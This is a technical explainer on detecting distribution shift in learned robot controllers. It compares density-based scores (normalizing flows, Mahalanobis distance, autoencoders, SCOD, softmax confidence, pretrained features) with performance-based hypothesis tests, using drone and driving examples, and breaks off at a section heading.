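# Detecting distribution shift in learned controllers: unusual inputs versus lower task performance

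## Learned controllers and two meanings of "out of distribution"

A learned controller is a control program that learns its behaviour from data. It is usually a neural network, and researchers have trained such networks to fly drones, pick up mugs and drive cars. A network that performs well under its training conditions may perform badly under others, often without any outward sign of the change. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the controller encounters in use. A shift detector is a second program that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when it finds evidence of a shift.

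A density-based detector uses a model of the training data to flag inputs with a low probability, or a low score that stands in for probability. A decision-relevant detector measures or predicts how well the controller does its task, and flags a decline. The two kinds often disagree, partly because their designers mean different things by "out of distribution" (OOD), the usual term for what a detector should find.

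### A drone with a depth camera

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained a small drone to fly through a field of obstacles. The drone's policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, is a neural network that stays fixed after training. It takes a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface, and scores a set of manoeuvres that the researchers had recorded on the real drone. In the laboratory flights, a motion-capture system supplied the obstacle positions, and software computed the depth image that a camera on the drone would have taken.

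The environment is everything outside the drone that affects a flight, such as the position of the obstacles or the wind. A rollout, or episode, is one complete run of the policy in one environment. The training environments were simulated fields of randomly placed cylinders, with 10,000 fields for a preliminary stage and another 10,000 for the final stage.

After each rollout the drone receives a cost, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how close it came to an obstacle:

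$$C = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to any obstacle during the flight, and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the distance beyond which the designers no longer care how close the obstacles are. With a threshold of 500 mm, a drone that passes an obstacle at 200 mm incurs a cost of 0.6, and one that stays at least 500 mm from every obstacle incurs none. The expected cost is the average cost over all environments a distribution could produce. Nobody can observe it directly, but the average cost over a number of rollouts gives an estimate.

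Many designers use a reward instead, where a high number means that the task went well. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a drone policy on a weighted sum of eleven reward terms, including the distance to the goal and the proximity of obstacles. The policy received a further reward of 2.0 for reaching the goal.

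In *OOD-RL-Bench*, by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), the policy issues a new command about twelve times per simulated second, and each command changes what the camera records next. They point to this loop as the main difference from image classification, where the classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs. A gust that pushes a drone towards a wall alters the next image, which alters the next command. A small shift at the start of a flight can therefore lead to views that never occurred in training.

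### Kinds of distribution shift

The usual vocabulary for distribution shifts comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label $y$ from an input $x$. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains this vocabulary using the example of a future delivery drone with several learned parts.

In a covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Engineers might train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly at night, which changes the images but not the correct label for each one. In a label shift, the label distribution $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. If a pedestrian detector goes to a country where more people walk, it encounters more pedestrians, but they look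 the same as before. A concept shift is a change in the process that generates the data. If the drone's actuators wear out, the same command no longer produces the same motion, and a learned model of the flight dynamics becomes wrong. A concept shift may be sudden or build up over months.

These categories fit a policy only loosely, because its training data contain no labels. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) therefore propose dividing anomalies into sensory and semantic ones instead. Sensory anomalies, such as dust on a camera lens, change the observation but not the physics. Semantic anomalies change how the environment responds to actions. The paper's example is a change in gravity, and wind would be another for a drone.

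The type of shift does not determine whether it harms performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) construct a label shift in which the share of one class falls from 70 percent to 30 percent. The two classes lie far apart, so a classifier that separated them well before the shift still does so afterwards. They also doubt that real shifts fit neatly into categories such as label shift. In medical diagnosis, the prevalence of a disease changes over time, and its symptoms may change too as pathogens mutate and partially effective drugs come into use. They argue that the distinction between harmful and benign shifts is what matters for raising alarms.

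### Two definitions of OOD

Sinha and colleagues observe that there is no generally accepted, precise definition of OOD and that authors often leave theirs implicit. Most uses of the term fit one of two definitions. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of training environments, $\mathcal{D}'$ the distribution of deployment environments, and $C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ the expected cost of the policy $\pi$ under $\mathcal{D}$.

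- **Distribution-based:** the new environments are OOD if $\mathcal{D}' \neq \mathcal{D}$.
- **Performance-based:** the new environments are OOD if $C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) > C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$.

Mittag and colleagues follow the distribution-based definition, as does most work on reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this definition counts nearly every deployment as out of distribution, because no building or forest matches a simulator exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with an image classifier tested at different brightness levels. Accuracy falls from 93.7 percent at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4 percent at 2, 55.2 percent at 3 and 37.9 percent at 4, but nothing in the images marks the point where they leave the training distribution.

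Farid and colleagues adopt the performance-based definition. It is one-sided, so if the drone moves to a field with fewer obstacles and its expected cost falls, the new field counts as within distribution, however different it looks. The classification also depends on the policy, because two networks trained on the same data may perform differently in the same wind, and on the cost function. Suppose a shift reduces the drone's clearance on every flight from 600 mm to 350 mm. With a threshold of 300 mm, the cost stays at zero and the flights count as within distribution, but with a threshold of 500 mm, the cost rises from zero to 0.3 and the same flights are OOD.

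Under this definition, a single depth image cannot be OOD, because expected cost is defined over a distribution of environments. Expected cost is also an average, so it can stay level while collisions become more frequent if ordinary flights improve enough to make up for them. A designer who cares mostly about collisions needs a cost function that weights them heavily.

Related definitions exist outside robotics. Guérin and colleagues call an input to a perception network "out of model scope" if the network gives the wrong answer, which applies the performance criterion to individual inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas count a shift as harmful only if the expected loss rises by more than an amount fixed in advance, whereas for Farid and colleagues any rise is enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also requires more than just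 any rise, defining harm as an excessive rise in expected loss over its level on the source data.

Using "out of distribution" (OOD) for both unusual inputs and lower task performance causes trouble. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on detecting runways from landing aircraft, complain that the literature on OOD monitoring mixes up the two ideas, and they use OOD only for departures from the training distribution. It makes sense to do the same, and to call a shift harmful if it raises the policy's expected cost and harmless otherwise.

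A network's uncertainty about its own output is different from both meanings of "out of distribution". Sinha and colleagues call it functional uncertainty. One of its causes is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and can be reduced by adding more. Epistemic uncertainty can be high without any distribution shift, because some inputs are rare even in the training distribution. It can also be high without affecting the task. If the delivery drone's vision network fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away, the flight will probably go on as planned, but failing to detect a nearby tree may end it.

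### False alarms and missed detections

Inputs can be typical or unusual relative to the training data, and performance can be harmed or unharmed. All four combinations occur in the drone experiments by Farid and colleagues.

| | Performance unharmed | Performance harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | New obstacle fields from the training distribution | Familiar obstacle fields with a strong wind, which the depth image does not record |
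| **Unusual input** | Fields of four randomly placed obstacles, where the expected cost is almost the same as in training | Fields with smaller gaps between the obstacles |

A false alarm is an alarm raised when performance has not dropped, and a missed detection is a drop in performance that raises no alarm. A detector that responded perfectly to unusual inputs, and to nothing else, would raise an alarm throughout the bottom row of the table, so it would give a false alarm for the four obstacles and miss the wind. A detector that responded perfectly to drops in performance would raise an alarm throughout the right-hand column and make neither error, but in practice it has to estimate performance from limited data.

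These definitions of the two errors assume that the detector is meant to detect harm. Many experiments instead score detectors against the distribution-based definition, under which an alarm for the four obstacles counts as a success. Error rates from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable, even when they have the same names.

A large shift can be harmless. Dutta and colleagues trained their policy in simulation on a drone of 0.752 kg, then flew it outdoors, without further training, on a commercial drone more than ten times as heavy. They report successful, collision-free flights in trials totalling 650 metres. To prepare the policy for such a change, they had included sensor noise and penalised jerky commands during training. The flights do not show that the expected cost stayed exactly the same, but an alarm that grounded the drone because of its weight would have prevented successful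 flights.

Each alarm triggers a fallback, an action meant to be safe, such as stopping, hovering or calling a human. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone could switch to a very conservative policy or stop operating, and Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that parks at the side of the road. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that unnecessary alarms cause delays and raise running costs. A fallback may also be dangerous in itself. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone that lands immediately might come down on a busy road.

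A missed detection leaves the policy in control when it is no longer fit to be, and a late alarm can have the same effect. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) flew a drone through forest at up to 7.5 metres per second. At that top speed, the drone travels 7.5 metres if the alarm is one second late.

### Hypothesis tests

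A detector that works from measured costs has to allow for chance, since a few bad flights can occur without any shift. The standard tool is a hypothesis test, which starts from a null hypothesis, here that expected cost has not risen. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the user must choose a threshold for the p-value, called the significance level, which is often 5 percent. If the p-value falls below it, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the detector raises an alarm.

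Take a simple case in which the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the policy crashes in 10 percent of training environments. At a new site it crashes in four flights out of ten. If the crash rate were still 10 percent, four or more crashes in ten independent flights would occur with a probability of about 1.3 percent. That is below 5 percent, so the detector raises an alarm. Three crashes would give a p-value of about 7 percent and no alarm. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would depend on how common harmful shifts are in the first place.)

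The significance level limits false alarms but does not directly limit missed detections. If the true crash rate at the new site had tripled to 30 percent, ten flights would still produce three or fewer crashes about 65 percent of the time, and the detector would not raise an alarm. More flights would make the test more sensitive, but each one risks another crash. The example also assumes that the crash rate in training is known exactly. In practice it is estimated, so Farid and colleagues compare new costs with a guaranteed upper bound on the expected training cost.

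Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 64 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm across twenty independent batches of flights with no shift, and a detector that runs for months repeats its test far more often. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a sequential test, which the user can check after every new observation while the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

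## How density and atypicality scores are computed

A density-based detector can respond to a single camera image, whereas a hypothesis test on costs needs completed rollouts. The detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designer usually sets this threshold so that nearly all training images trigger no alarm.

Only some of these scores estimate a probability density. Others are used in place of one, and several are atypicality scores, which are computed from an already trained network and measure how much an input differs from the training data. Because the scores are based on different definitions of "unusual", two detectors may rank the same images differently.

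### Likelihood under a generative model

A designer can train a generative model on the policy's training inputs to learn their distribution, then use it to compute the density $p(x)$, or likelihood, of a new input $x$. Image densities are extremely small, so the usual score is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$, which is high for unusual inputs.

A normalizing flow is a generative model that gives this density exactly. It consists of an invertible function $g$ that turns each input into a vector of the same size. Training adjusts $g$ until the vectors from the training data resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

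$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(x);\,0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(g(x);\,0,I)$ is the standard normal density at $g(x)$, and the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Suppose a sensor's training readings follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The flow is then $g(x) = (x-10)/2$, and the log density is about −1.6 for a reading of 10 and about −6.1 for a reading of 16.

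For an image, the matrix in the formula has a row and a column for every pixel value, and its determinant would normally be slow to compute. The flows RealNVP and Glow avoid this by building $g$ from layers that each leave one part of their input unchanged and use that part to calculate how to scale and shift the rest. The determinant is then the product of the scaling factors.

A flow can also serve as the controller itself. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025) uses one to control a two-armed robot. Such a policy models the density of actions given an observation, so its likelihood measures how usual an action is for a particular image, not how usual the image is.

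The likelihood of a whole image depends on every pixel, including those that do not matter to the policy, and some generative models give images unlike their training data a higher likelihood than the training images themselves. Designers can instead model the density of features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes features from large vision networks pre-trained on general images and models their density with either a normalizing flow or a mixture model, which adds up several simpler distributions. It chooses the number of distributions in the mixture using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

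### Mahalanobis distance in feature space

A much simpler model of the features is a single normal distribution, or one for each class. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this model to image classifiers without retraining them. They ran the training images through the classifier and recorded the features $\phi(x)$. They then calculated the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. A new input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

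$$M(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and a second, uncorrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1. The same deviation along the second gives a squared distance of 16.

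If the features follow these normal distributions, a larger distance to the nearest mean corresponds to a lower density under the nearest class. This is the density of the features, so two images with identical features receive the same score, however different they look. Information that the network discards before the chosen layer therefore cannot affect the score.

A controller usually has no classes. For driving networks, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues fitted one normal distribution, without using labels, to the features of the entire training set and treated a large Mahalanobis distance from it as a sign of novelty.

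The covariance matrix often has no inverse, because some combinations of features never vary in the training data. *Igeood* (2022), which describes the method of Lee and colleagues, notes that implementations then use the pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists for any matrix. Designers can also add a small constant to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. The two remedies can produce very different scores. Suppose half of the training features are $(1,0)$ and half are $(-1,0)$, so that the second feature never varies. With the pseudo-inverse, the point $(1,1)$ scores 1, the same as the training point $(1,0)$, because the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions without variation. If the designer adds 0.01 to the diagonal instead, $(1,0)$ scores 0.99 and $(1,1)$ scores about 101.

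Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers of the network. According to *Igeood*, they fitted each layer's weight on a validation set that contained OOD examples. A robot's designer may not have such examples, and weights that suit one kind of shift may not suit another.

Later versions are designed to make the features fit the normal distribution better. Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) first rescales every feature vector to length 1. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it and also uses the variance of an input's distances to the class means.

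### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a bottleneck, a layer with far fewer numbers than the input. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains why this can reveal unfamiliar images. The network learns to compress the kind of image it was trained on, so it should compress other images badly and reproduce them with large errors. The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference between the $K$ pixels of the input $x$ and those of the reconstruction $y$:

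$$\text{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-y_k)^2$$

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a density, and treating high error as a sign of low density is an assumption. If the bottleneck is too wide, for example, the autoencoder may learn to copy almost any image, so unusual images would also have low error.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to decide when a robot should trust its neural network. In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50 percent faster with the network than with a safe baseline policy. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot reverted to the safe behaviour, which also let it collect training data from the new place.

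*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reports that Richter and Roy, whose robot was a model race car that drove through hallways, flagged an image if its error exceeded the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. About 1 percent of ordinary images exceed such a threshold by construction. At twelve images per second, that is about one false alarm every eight seconds, although the alarms would tend to come in bursts because successive images are similar.

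Chen and colleagues doubted that the method would work on real roads, where images contain many details that should not affect steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs. An autoencoder has to reproduce these details too, so an unfamiliar sign raises its error. They therefore trained the autoencoder on saliency masks, which highlight the pixels in each image that contribute most to the steering network's output. They also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and equals 1 for identical images.

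The choice of measure made a difference. In one example from Chen and colleagues, adding noise to an image and brightening it produced almost the same mean squared error (91.7 and 90.6), but the SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy image and 0.98 for the brighter one. They considered the higher SSIM for the brighter image appropriate because image networks tend to cope better with changes in brightness than with noise, although Guérin and colleagues found that strong changes in brightness can also ruin accuracy.

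In their main test, Chen and colleagues trained the steering network and the autoencoder on real driving images and used images from an indoor race course as the novel data. The average SSIM between a mask and its reconstruction was about 0.7 for 500 unseen road images and almost zero for 500 race-course images, and the detector flagged every race-course image. However, a public road and an indoor race course are easy to tell apart. When the novel data were road images with added noise, their scores were closer to those of the unaltered road images.

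Saliency masks make the score depend more on the policy. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) goes further by running both the original image and its reconstruction through the task network and comparing the two outputs. A change in the clouds no longer affects the score if it leaves the output unchanged. However, Chen and colleagues state that they do not aim to determine whether the steering network's output is correct, since it may be correct even for an unfamiliar image.

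### SCOD: atypicality from a network's gradients

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method that computes an atypicality score from the task network's own gradients. Many settings of a large network's weights would fit its training data about equally well. SCOD estimates how much the output for a new input would vary across these settings, without training more networks. This variation is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the settings would give nearly the same output if the training data had determined what it should be.

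The calculation treats the network's output as a probability distribution. For a network that predicts a single number, this might be a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with a variance of 1. A small change $dw$ in the weights alters this distribution. Sharma and colleagues measure the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and approximate it by $dw^\top F(x)\,dw$. The matrix $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix at input $x$:

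$$F(x) = J(x)^\top F_\theta\, J(x)$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, and $F_\theta$ relates changes in the outputs to changes in the distribution. For a single output with variance 1, $F_\theta$ equals 1 and $F(x)$ is $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The dataset Fisher matrix, $F_{\mathcal{D}}$, is the average of $F(x)$ over the $M$ training inputs. It shows which changes to the weights would alter the network's outputs on those inputs.

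Next comes the question of how far the weights could move and still fit the data. In Bayesian terms, this is the posterior distribution of the weights, which combines the data with a prior assumption about them. Here the prior is a normal distribution with variance $\varepsilon^2$ for each weight. The exact posterior of a large network is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit and wide in directions where it would make no difference. Sharma and colleagues use the covariance matrix

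$$\Sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(M F_{\mathcal{D}} + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

The score is the expected change in the output distribution when the weight change $dw$ comes from this normal distribution:

$$\text{Unc}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[dw^\top F(x)\, dw\right] = \text{Tr}\left(F(x)\,\Sigma^*\right)$$

The trace, $\text{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (Textbook derivations carry slightly different factors of two. The difference amounts to rescaling the score and the prior variance.)

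#### A worked example

Take a linear network with two input features and no constant term, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose output has a variance of 1. Its 100 training inputs are all either $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so $F(x) = xx^\top$, which is the same matrix for both training inputs. With a prior scale of $\varepsilon = 1$, the covariance matrix is

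$$\Sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}100.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1/201 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The data have pinned down $w_1$, whose variance is only $1/201$, and have left $w_2$ with its full prior variance of 1. The scores are

$$\text{Unc}(1,0) = \frac{1}{201} \approx 0.005, \qquad \text{Unc}(1,1) = \frac{1}{201} + 1 \approx 1.005$$

The score rises about 200-fold because the data never constrained $w_2$. If the learned value of $w_2$ is zero, the network gives the same output for both inputs, and a controller built on it would behave identically. If $w_2$ had kept a value of 5 from its random initialisation, the two outputs would differ by 5, but the score would still be 1.005, because the gradient of a linear network does not depend on its weights.

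SCOD's score is not a density. The input $(0,0)$ never occurs in the training data, but it scores lower than the training inputs. Its score is zero, the lowest possible, because the output there is zero whatever the weights are.

Sharma and colleagues call the score "task-relevant" because it tracks the network's output and ignores changes in the input that cannot affect it. But the output doesn't measure how well the whole system performs its task. For example, one of their networks estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. Uncertainty in that estimate may do little harm on a wide runway at low speed, and if the brakes fail, the aircraft can perform badly even when the estimate is certain.

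#### Making the score fast enough

The runway network, TaxiNet, has about 11.2 million weights. Its dataset Fisher matrix would have roughly 125 trillion entries and, at four bytes per entry, take up about 500 terabytes. SCOD avoids building it. Let $U$ contain the eigenvectors of $F_{\mathcal{D}}$, which are directions in the space of weights, and let $\lambda$ contain the corresponding eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the training data constrain each direction. If $F(x) = LL^\top$, where $L$ has one column per output, the score becomes

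$$\text{Unc}(x) = \varepsilon^2\lVert L\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2\left\lVert \text{diag}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1/(2M\varepsilon^2)}}\right)U^\top L\right\rVert^2$$

SCOD takes the output's total sensitivity to the weights and subtracts the part in directions the training data have constrained. Most eigenvalues are tiny, so the subtraction needs only the $k$ largest and their eigenvectors. Dropping the others subtracts slightly too little, so the approximate score can be too high but never too low.

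Before the robot goes into use, SCOD makes one pass over the training data. For each training input, it computes the output and its gradients and adds them to a sketch, a much smaller matrix formed by multiplying the Fisher matrix by random matrices. It then uses the sketch to approximate the Fisher matrix's leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For TaxiNet, this took less than 30 minutes for 30,000 images, and the researchers kept seven eigenvectors.

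At run time, the network processes each new input as usual. SCOD then computes the gradients of each output, multiplies them by the stored eigenvectors and applies the formula. It no longer needs the training data, but the amount of computation grows with the number of outputs because each output requires its own backward pass through the network.

Even the sketch needs memory proportional to the number of weights. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) combined sketching with Lanczos' algorithm, an iterative method for finding leading eigenvectors, in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. Their score's memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, and they report that it consistently outperformed existing methods when memory was scarce.

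#### Experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on six tasks, each with OOD data from a different source. They trained one network to predict the quality of red wines and used white wines as OOD data. They trained TaxiNet on simulated images of clear mornings, and the OOD images showed clouds, afternoons and evenings. Three tasks used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: estimating how far a digit is rotated, telling zeros from ones, and recognising the digits 0 to 4. The last task was to classify photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10.

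The first of four baselines, a deep ensemble, trains five networks from different starting points and derives the uncertainty from their combined output. Local ensembles, like SCOD, use the leading directions of curvature of one trained network. KFAC Laplace also applies the Laplace approximation, but ignores interactions between layers and runs the network repeatedly with different sampled weights. The naive baseline uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly over the classes. The regression networks output a single estimate without probabilities, so their naive score is constant.

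The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The run time per input, in milliseconds, is in brackets.

| Task | SCOD | SCOD, last layers only | Deep ensemble | Local ensembles | KFAC Laplace | Naive |
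|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.966 (1.2) | 0.963 (1.0) | 0.870 (2.0) | 0.933 (1.0) | 0.945 (6.2) | 0.500 (0.2) |
| Digit rotation | 0.909 (1.9) | 0.952 (1.2) | 0.788 (3.8) | 0.677 (1.7) | 0.779 (11.7) | 0.500 (0.5) |
| TaxiNet | 0.995 (18.1) | 1.000 (7.3) | 1.000 (30.8) | 0.842 (13.9) | 0.994 (106.8) | 0.500 (2.1) |
| Zeros and ones | 0.983 (1.7) | 0.985 (1.2) | 0.982 (3.3) | 0.974 (3.1) | 0.972 (9.6) | 0.972 (0.5) |
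| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.963 (6.1) | 0.964 (4.3) | 0.965 (3.2) | 0.957 (6.3) | 0.957 (9.6) | 0.958 (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 (140.6) | 0.932 (56.7) | not tested | 0.919 (152.2) | 0.920 (840.2) | 0.922 (10.9) |

SCOD did best on the regression tasks, where it usually matched or beat a deep ensemble in less time. On the classification tasks its lead was small, and on CIFAR-10 the full version did worse than the naive baseline, which was also about thirteen times as fast. Restricting SCOD to the last layers usually helped, and the researchers suspect this is because early layers respond to patterns found in most natural images. For TaxiNet and CIFAR-10, though, the restricted version also kept more eigenvectors, which may explain part of the gain.

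In a test that came closer to measuring performance, the researchers took clear-weather images from the whole day and counted an image as OOD if TaxiNet's error on it exceeded a fixed threshold. SCOD again separated the two groups almost perfectly, so in this case high scores did correspond to large errors. The test did not include an aircraft steering by TaxiNet's estimates, and Sharma and colleagues name adapting the method to the control task as future work.

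### Classifier confidence

The naive baseline belongs to a family of scores that use only a classifier's output. A classifier first computes a number $z_i$ for each class $i$, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability, and MaxLogit is the largest logit. A detector based on either score raises an alarm when the value is low. The two scores can flag different inputs, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the logits $(2, 0)$ and $(12, 10)$ both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.88, but their MaxLogit scores are 2 and 12.

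Softmax probabilities describe how likely each class is for a given input, not how likely the input itself is, so scores computed from them are not densities. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a picture that could be labelled either a hog or a comic book. A classifier may have low confidence in its label for this picture even if the training data contain many similar ones, and it may be highly confident about a toy hog that resembles nothing in the training data.

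"Beyond Confidence: Reliable Models Should Also Consider Atypicality" defines the atypicality of an input as $-\max_y \log p(x \mid y)$, the negative log density of the input under the class that fits it best. The paper estimates this density by fitting normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix to the network's features, much as Lee and colleagues did. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for more atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident, so atypicality provides information about errors that confidence alone does not.

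Confidence scores can be computed for some controllers. The drone policy of Farid and colleagues scores a fixed set of manoeuvres, and a softmax function can turn these scores into probabilities. Farid and colleagues compared their own detector with softmax scores. The maximum softmax probability may be low when there are two equally good ways around an obstacle, even though either manoeuvre would be safe. A network that outputs only a steering angle has no softmax probabilities.

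### Scores from pre-trained representations

Recent work suggests that the choice of features can matter more than the choice of score. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared two detectors that need no class labels, using features from large pre-trained networks without fine-tuning the networks. Most of their image tests used three sizes of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Their text tests used the older language model BERT and three sizes of the newer Qwen3.

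One detector is the Mahalanobis distance to a single normal distribution, with a small constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The other, ReSCOPED, measures typicality. It trains a small diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data, on the features of the training data. This model estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the log density at a feature vector $z$, and ReSCOPED computes the ratio

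$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the ratio is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. When $d$ is large, nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so their ratio is close to 1. The centre has the highest density but a ratio of zero, so ReSCOPED would flag it as atypical. For other distributions the usual ratio may differ from 1, and ReSCOPED flags ratios that were rare among the training data.

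On six pairings of small image datasets, the Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.977 with the smallest DINOv3 network and 0.991 with the largest. ReSCOPED averaged 0.975 and 0.988 with the same two networks. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 0.904, and another, the negative log-likelihood of a diffusion model, averaged 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. The earlier methods did not use DINOv3's features, so the gap does not show that the newer detectors themselves are better.

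The researchers also ran a harder test, with 200 classes from the ImageNet collection as ordinary data and two sets of similar-looking images as OOD data. The average AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose from 0.707 with the smallest network to 0.887 with the largest, and that of ReSCOPED rose from 0.614 to 0.882, so the choice of detector hardly mattered with the largest network.

The results for text were similar but less uniform. On CLINC150, a collection of user requests, the Mahalanobis detector improved from 0.791 with BERT to 0.903 with the largest Qwen3 model, and ReSCOPED improved from 0.815 to 0.900. On a second benchmark, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 0.965 with BERT to 0.951 with the largest Qwen3 model. The Mahalanobis detector also got worse in one image test, which used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. Its AUROC fell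 from 0.997 to 0.983 as the DINOv3 network grew.

All of these tests use the distribution-based definition of OOD, so their scores do not measure harm. Features from a general-purpose network may also describe parts of a scene that a particular policy ignores. Chen and colleagues tried to solve this problem with saliency masks.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Barkley and colleagues trained ReSCOPED's diffusion model in two minutes on one graphics card. With the largest Qwen3 model, the detector added about 5.4 milliseconds per input. A policy that issues twelve commands per second has about 83 milliseconds for each. Running the pre-trained network takes additional time, unless the policy already uses its features.

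## Why unusual inputs can be harmless and usual ones harmful

Designers fit a density model to observations without using the cost function. Suppose a drone with a colour camera moves to a building where every wall is an unfamiliar colour but the gaps between obstacles are as wide as in training. Its images may get the same low density as images from a building with familiar colours and narrower gaps. The new colours are probably harmless and the narrower gaps may cause crashes, but the density does not indicate which changes affect the task.

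To state this more exactly, let $c(e)$ be the policy's cost in environment $e$, averaged over chance events such as sensor noise. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the densities of the training and deployment environments. The change in expected cost is

$$C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) - C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \int c(e)\,\bigl(p'(e) - p(e)\bigr)\,de$$

A shift raises the expected cost if it makes environments where the policy does badly more likely. New observations give some information about the new distribution $p'$, and a density model may approximate the original distribution $p$, but neither gives the cost function $c$. Any shift can be harmful under one cost function and harmless under another. A detector that ignores $c$ gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

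### A bound on the change in cost

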